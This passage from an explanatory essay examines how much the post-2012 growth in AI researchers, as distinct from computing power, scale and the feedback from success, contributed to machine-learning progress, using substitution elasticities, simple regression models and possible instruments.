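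The division involves some judgement. Jimmy Ba was a student at Toronto, where he might well have taken up neural networks without AlexNet, and Szegedy had joined Google in 2010. Reclassifying these two would leave seven newcomers out of 16. The sample is also small, with only five methods, chosen because they became famous.

The employers listed in the table are even weaker evidence about the effect of added researchers. Three of the five methods came from companies, but Kaiming He and Jian Sun already worked at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 2012. Google's purchase of DNNresearch brought it three researchers who were already in the field. In 2015, Hinton and two Google colleagues published a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. That paper counts as Google's output, but Hinton had been working on neural networks for decades and would have continued at Toronto. Google may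 have made him more productive by giving him larger computers and new colleagues, but that gain came from better resources, not from an additional researcher.

Even when a newcomer made an advance, someone else might have made it soon afterwards. In May 2015, seven months before residual networks appeared, Schmidhuber and two colleagues published highway networks, which also let information skip layers. Adam combined ideas from two earlier training methods. The Transformer built on attention, a technique that lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Dzmitry Bahdanau, himself a newcomer on an internship in Montreal, had introduced attention for translation in 2014 with Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio. If several groups were close to the same idea, removing one author would have delayed it by months. The delay might have been years without everyone who joined the field after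 2012, but its length can't be worked out from a list of authors.

Such lists also leave out most of what the added researchers did. Thousands of people tried methods that did not work, tested other people's methods on new problems and wrote the software that everyone used. Failed attempts help only if others hear about them. *Position (2024)*, a paper calling for more publication of negative results, argues that the number of people has made the field inefficient, because researchers rarely publish failures and others then use computing power to repeat the same experiments. Such duplication would lower λ, though the paper does not measure by how much.

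Growth may also have made good work harder to recognise. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship (2018)* warns that rapid expansion leaves fewer experienced reviewers for each paper, and that inexperienced reviewers are more likely to demand a new network design or miss serious errors. It welcomes the expansion overall and says that experienced researchers make many of the same mistakes.

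Team sizes suggest another reason for falling productivity per person. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find* reports that AI papers gained more authors and cited more earlier work between 1983 and 2023. It interprets this as a growing burden of knowledge, meaning that each researcher has to learn more before contributing. Larger teams could also reflect bigger experiments or looser authorship rules. If the burden is real, some of the added labour went into learning existing knowledge, and a headcount includes that time as if it were new research.

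## Can the effect of more researchers be told apart from computing power and from success attracting people?

Researchers who joined a large laboratory after 2012 got more chips as well as more colleagues, and many of them came because deep learning was already succeeding. Both facts make it easy to overestimate what the added researchers achieved. An analyst who counts only researchers will credit them with any progress due to the extra chips. Some of the correlation between researchers and progress also exists because progress attracted researchers.

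Ignoring experiment compute could greatly overstate the effect of adding staff. Suppose 1% more staff adds 0.5% to progress, 1% more experiment compute adds 0.25%, and experiment compute always grows three times as fast as staff. Each 1% increase in staff then comes with 3% more compute, and progress rises by 1.25%. Anyone who counted only staff would credit them with the whole 1.25%, two and a half times their true effect.

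### Substitutes and complements

Including experiment compute as another input helps only if the analyst knows how it combines with labour. Suppose a laboratory's 10 researchers run 100 experiments a month. If every finding takes one researcher and 10 experiments, hiring 10 more researchers without buying chips adds no findings. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. If instead one researcher can work out by reasoning what would otherwise take 10 experiments, the inputs are perfect substitutes. The staff and the experiments then each produce half of the findings, so doubling the staff raises output by 50%.

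Most real cases lie somewhere between perfect complements and perfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures where, from 0 for perfect complements to infinity for perfect substitutes. Inputs count as complements if σ is below 1 and as substitutes if it is above 1. A σ of exactly 1 gives the kind of formula that Douglas and Verstyuk used, with a fixed exponent for each input. The table shows the laboratory's output as a multiple of its starting level.

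| How staff and experiments combine | Twice the staff | 100 times the staff | Twice as much of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exponents of 0.5 each (σ = 1) | 1.4 | 10 | 2 |
| Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) | 1.5 | 50.5 | 2 |

A laboratory that doubles both its staff and its chips doubles its output in every row. Staff and chips mostly grew together after 2012, so the historical record contains little evidence that could distinguish the rows.

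Much of the recent interest in σ comes from forecasts in which AI systems do the research, because a company could then have 100 times the "staff" without 100 times the chips for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would hold such research back. Tadepalli notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves this bottleneck out of the model.

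### Staff and computing power at four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wants to do. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, it should use more computing per employee, and σ is the strength of that response:

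ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research computing and staff, σ, at 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with about 28% more computing per employee. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its leading models, σ dropped to −0.10. Their theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which staff and computing would be perfect complements.

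The two versions disagree because they measure the price of computing differently. In both, wages made up a shrinking share of research budgets. One version uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages. If laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it got cheaper, they were probably using it in place of staff. The other uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose because leading models' computing needs grew faster than computing prices fell. For example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper but the leading model needs 1,000 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs 100 times more. If laboratories spent a growing share on computing even as these experiments got more expensive, they probably couldn't use staff in its place.

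The choice between the two versions therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. For instance, Krizhevsky and his colleagues tested the simpler unit function on a four-layer network, and it also worked in AlexNet. If most ideas carry over to larger networks like this, the version with raw computing power is closer to the truth.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had estimates of the computing used to train models, but not of that used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. They acknowledge that this practically assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate that relies on it could be badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation,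 which probably explains much of that estimate's 98% fit.

The estimate of 2.58 is not robust either. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently, which would make researchers and computing power slight complements. Their headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Laboratories may also have bought more chips because they had learned that larger models work better, regardless of what researchers cost. It is hard to tell from this study whether the people these laboratories hired could have achieved much without the extra chips.

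### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that measures of algorithmic efficiency, which are meant to separate better methods from more computing power, often fail to do so for language models. An earlier study had estimated that language models' training methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, reversed individual improvements, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the computing. With all the tested changes combined, the modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a type of network common in language processing before the transformer, while multiplying the separate gains would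 have predicted 21.7 times.

Most of the larger gains appeared only in larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the transformer's advantage grew with model size. They estimate that it was about 77-fold with the computing used for training in 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 352-fold with that used in 2023. The measured gain from one invention thus more than quadrupled in six years without any new discovery, because companies were training bigger models. A better way of dividing computing between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold gain, which also depended on scale. Counted in doublings, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

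The number of researchers also rose between 2017 and 2023, so an analyst who related efficiency to headcount would credit researchers with gains that came from larger computing budgets. But those budgets would not have brought these gains if nobody had invented the transformer, and engineers had to make the larger training runs work.

The image recognition figures used in earlier calculations may have a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If efficiency had doubled every nine months, it would have fallen about 650-fold. Part of the difference may come from how efficiency was measured, but gains at AlexNet's modest level of performance could also be smaller than gains at higher levels. Dividing the slower rate of efficiency growth by the growth rate in the number of authors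 gives an r of 0.85 instead of 1.45.

The 88% is uncertain because the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million adjustable weights, and they extrapolated from there to the computing budgets of 2023. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The reconstruction also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. If the 22,000-fold estimate is right and none of the unexplained part depends on scale, the scale-dependent share falls from 88% to 72%.

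### When AI does part of the research

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code with little supervision, now do some of the work that a headcount is meant to measure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time) for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the human staff's.

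It is unclear how much research labour this adds. For every 100 researchers there were 310 agents' worth of running time. If an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human one, total research labour was equivalent to 131 people, and if it is worth half, 255. A headcount would show 100 in both cases, and the researchers would appear to have become more productive.

No single conversion rate is likely to work, because agents are much better at some tasks than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

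Spending is no better as a measure of research labour. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 by the November report, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Research labour almost certainly did not quadruple in that time. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if agents can do only some parts of research, each further unit of computing they use adds less, because human labour becomes the bottleneck.

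Even with full access to its own records, OpenAI can't easily separate the effect of labour from that of computing power. Its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as agent use rose, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

This problem hardly matters for the decade after AlexNet. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. They consider this assumption easy to defend up to 2023 but borderline for 2024, and leaving out 2024 barely changed their estimates. For 2026, headcount clearly understates research labour at the leading laboratories. Progress also now raises research input much faster than before, because a better coding agent adds labour as soon as researchers start using it, while AlexNet's success took years to produce new PhD graduates.

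### Two equations for progress and input

A simple model shows what reverse causation does to an estimate. Let a be the growth of efficiency in a given period and i the growth of research input, both measured as differences from their normal rates:

a = λ′i + u

i = φa + v

λ′ (lambda prime) is the number of percentage points that one extra point of input growth adds to progress. It is a simplified relative of the duplication exponent, λ, and ignores depletion and delays. φ (phi) is how strongly progress attracts more input. The shock u covers changes in progress that don't come from added input, such as an unexpected discovery. The shock v covers changes in input that don't come from progress, such as a government decision to fund more doctorates. The model assumes that u and v are unrelated.

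Suppose λ′ and φ are both 0.5, and a breakthrough adds 10 points to progress. This success attracts 5 points of input, which add 2.5 points to progress, which attract another 1.25 points of input, and so on. Progress ends up 13.3 points higher, a third more than from the breakthrough alone. In general, feedback multiplies a shock to progress by 1/(1 − λ′φ), which is 1.33 here.

An analyst who sees only a and i might estimate λ′ with a regression, which divides the covariance of the two by the variance of i. Solving the equations gives:

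a = (u + λ′v)/(1 − λ′φ)

i = (v + φu)/(1 − λ′φ)

If u and v have equal variances, the regression estimate is (λ′ + φ)/(1 + φ²), or 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. The true effect is 0.5, so the analyst overestimates it by 60%. The table shows how the error depends on the other values.

| True effect (λ′) | Response of input to progress (φ) | Variance of u compared with v | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
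| 0.5 | 0.5 | One quarter | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Four times | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | Equal | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Equal | 0 |

The bias is largest when most of the variation comes from surprises in the research itself. This was probably true of the years just after 2012, because AlexNet was a surprise and no comparable outside event was bringing people into the field. In the fourth row, added researchers achieve nothing, but the regression still gives 0.4. The last row resembles what may have happened in the Stockfish data. If people lent more computers when progress was stuck, an input that works could appear useless.

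Collecting more data makes these estimates more precise but no less biased. A common remedy is to use the previous year's input, since this year's progress can't have caused it. But that works only if shocks to progress are short-lived. Deep networks kept their advantage for years, so the unexpected success that attracted people in 2013 was still speeding up progress in 2014.

The synthetic control study of company papers concerns φ, the effect of success on research input. Even with a perfect estimate of φ, an analyst could not work out λ′ unless they also knew the sizes of the two kinds of shock.

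### The search for an instrument

Economists usually deal with reverse causation by finding an instrument, a variable that changes the input and affects the outcome only through that input. Suppose a government funds new doctorates for reasons unrelated to machine learning, and this adds 10 points to input growth. After feedback, input growth is 13.3 points higher and progress is 6.7 points higher. The analyst can divide 6.7 by 13.3 to get the true effect, 0.5, without knowing φ.

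Instrumental variables are rare in AI research, and Erdil and colleagues found none that they trusted for Stockfish. Events that lead people to lend more computers, such as a new version winning a tournament, usually reflect progress in the program itself. Instruments also make estimates less precise, because they use only part of the variation in the input. Erdil and colleagues write that input measures often fail to improve the fit of the Jones law even when all of the variation is used.

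For their own, narrower question, Whitfill and Wu used the general level of skilled wages where each laboratory is based as an instrument. These wages affect what a laboratory must pay researchers but should not otherwise change how it combines them with chips. The estimates of σ were 2.77 and 0.13, so the two versions still contradicted each other. In the version with near-frontier experiments, the usual statistic for an instrument's strength was 9.9, just below the common minimum of 10. Another weakness is that the AI boom may itself have raised wages in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both based.

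Universities' earlier strength in AI is a more promising source of variation. Tania Babina and her co-authors used it to study how investment in AI affects companies. Companies that had long recruited from universities strong in AI found it easier to hire AI staff when demand rose. This is a reasonable instrument for studying the sales growth of a bank or a retailer, which probably did not choose where to recruit with deep learning in mind.

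It works less well for progress in machine learning, because strong universities supply ideas as well as graduates. Toronto trained Krizhevsky and Sutskever, but it also produced AlexNet and dropout. A laboratory with close ties to Toronto might have improved faster even if it had hired nobody. Comparing laboratories would also miss how each one's discoveries helped the others. It could also count a result as a gain when one laboratory had only reached it a few months before its competitors.

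Visa rules come closer to a real experiment. From 2013, American companies asked for more H-1B visas, the main type for skilled foreign workers, than the yearly limit allowed, so the government chose among the applications by lottery. The draw didn't depend on a company's research prospects. Immigrants also made up more than half of the growth in AI researchers at US companies, so visas mattered a good deal to the industry.

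But a researcher who loses the lottery may still do research. A large company can often employ the same person in London or Toronto, and American universities are exempt from the limit. The lottery therefore changes where researchers work more than how many there are worldwide. It could show an additional researcher's effect on one company, but the main question is how the additional researchers affected the whole field.

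Limits on hardware supply, such as a chip shortage or an export ban, would mainly help to estimate the effect of experiment compute. On their own, they could not identify the effect of researchers, because an analyst needs at least one instrument for each input. Gundlach and colleagues found another problem. A shortage makes companies train smaller models, which lowers measured efficiency even if researchers discover just as much. Companies with few chips might also put more of their staff to work on efficiency, which would raise it. The US restrictions on chip exports to China are also a doubtful instrument because the government introduced them partly in response to progress in AI.

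OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 illustrate both ways an instrument can fail. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, the company limited where researchers could run it. The number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so total computing for this kind of research hardly changed. The restrictions were also a response to progress. OpenAI interprets the shift as a sign that computing power will generally move to another use when new rules limit one.

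### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Even perfect estimates would not give a single way to divide the credit for later progress between the 2012 breakthrough and the surge in researchers, because the breakthrough partly caused the surge. In the example with feedback, the breakthrough raised progress by 13.3 points. None of that gain would have occurred without it, so it caused 100% of the gain. If nobody had joined the field in response, progress would have risen by only 10 points, so the new researchers caused 25%. The shares add up to 125% because both include the 3.3 points from people whom the breakthrough attracted.

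The surge also had causes other than the breakthrough, such as growing demand for data specialists. Suppose these add 6 points to input growth on top of the breakthrough's effect. With λ′ and φ still at 0.5, input growth is then 14.7 points higher than normal and progress is 17.3 points higher.

| What the analyst removes | Progress lost | Share of the 17.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| The breakthrough, and the people it attracted | 13.3 points | 77% |
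| All added input, whatever attracted it | 7.3 points | 42% |
| Only the input that the breakthrough attracted | 3.3 points | 19% |

The shares for the breakthrough and for all added input total 119% because they overlap by 19%, as shown in the last row. Subtracting the overlap from either share would bring the total to 100%, but that share would no longer describe what happens without its cause. A government deciding whether to train more researchers needs the effect of added input, while someone studying how history would have gone without AlexNet needs the effect of the breakthrough, including the people it attracted.

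Residual networks are an example of how the effects of earlier success and of more researchers overlap. Two of the four researchers who developed them were new to deep learning. If AlexNet's success drew those two to the field, their contribution is an effect of both AlexNet and the growth in the number of researchers.

Shares can also add up to more than 100% when neither cause produced the other, as with companies that needed both a working method and enough money to expand. The transformer's advantage grew from 77-fold to 352-fold, and none of that growth would have happened without both the transformer's invention in 2017 and the much larger training budgets that followed.
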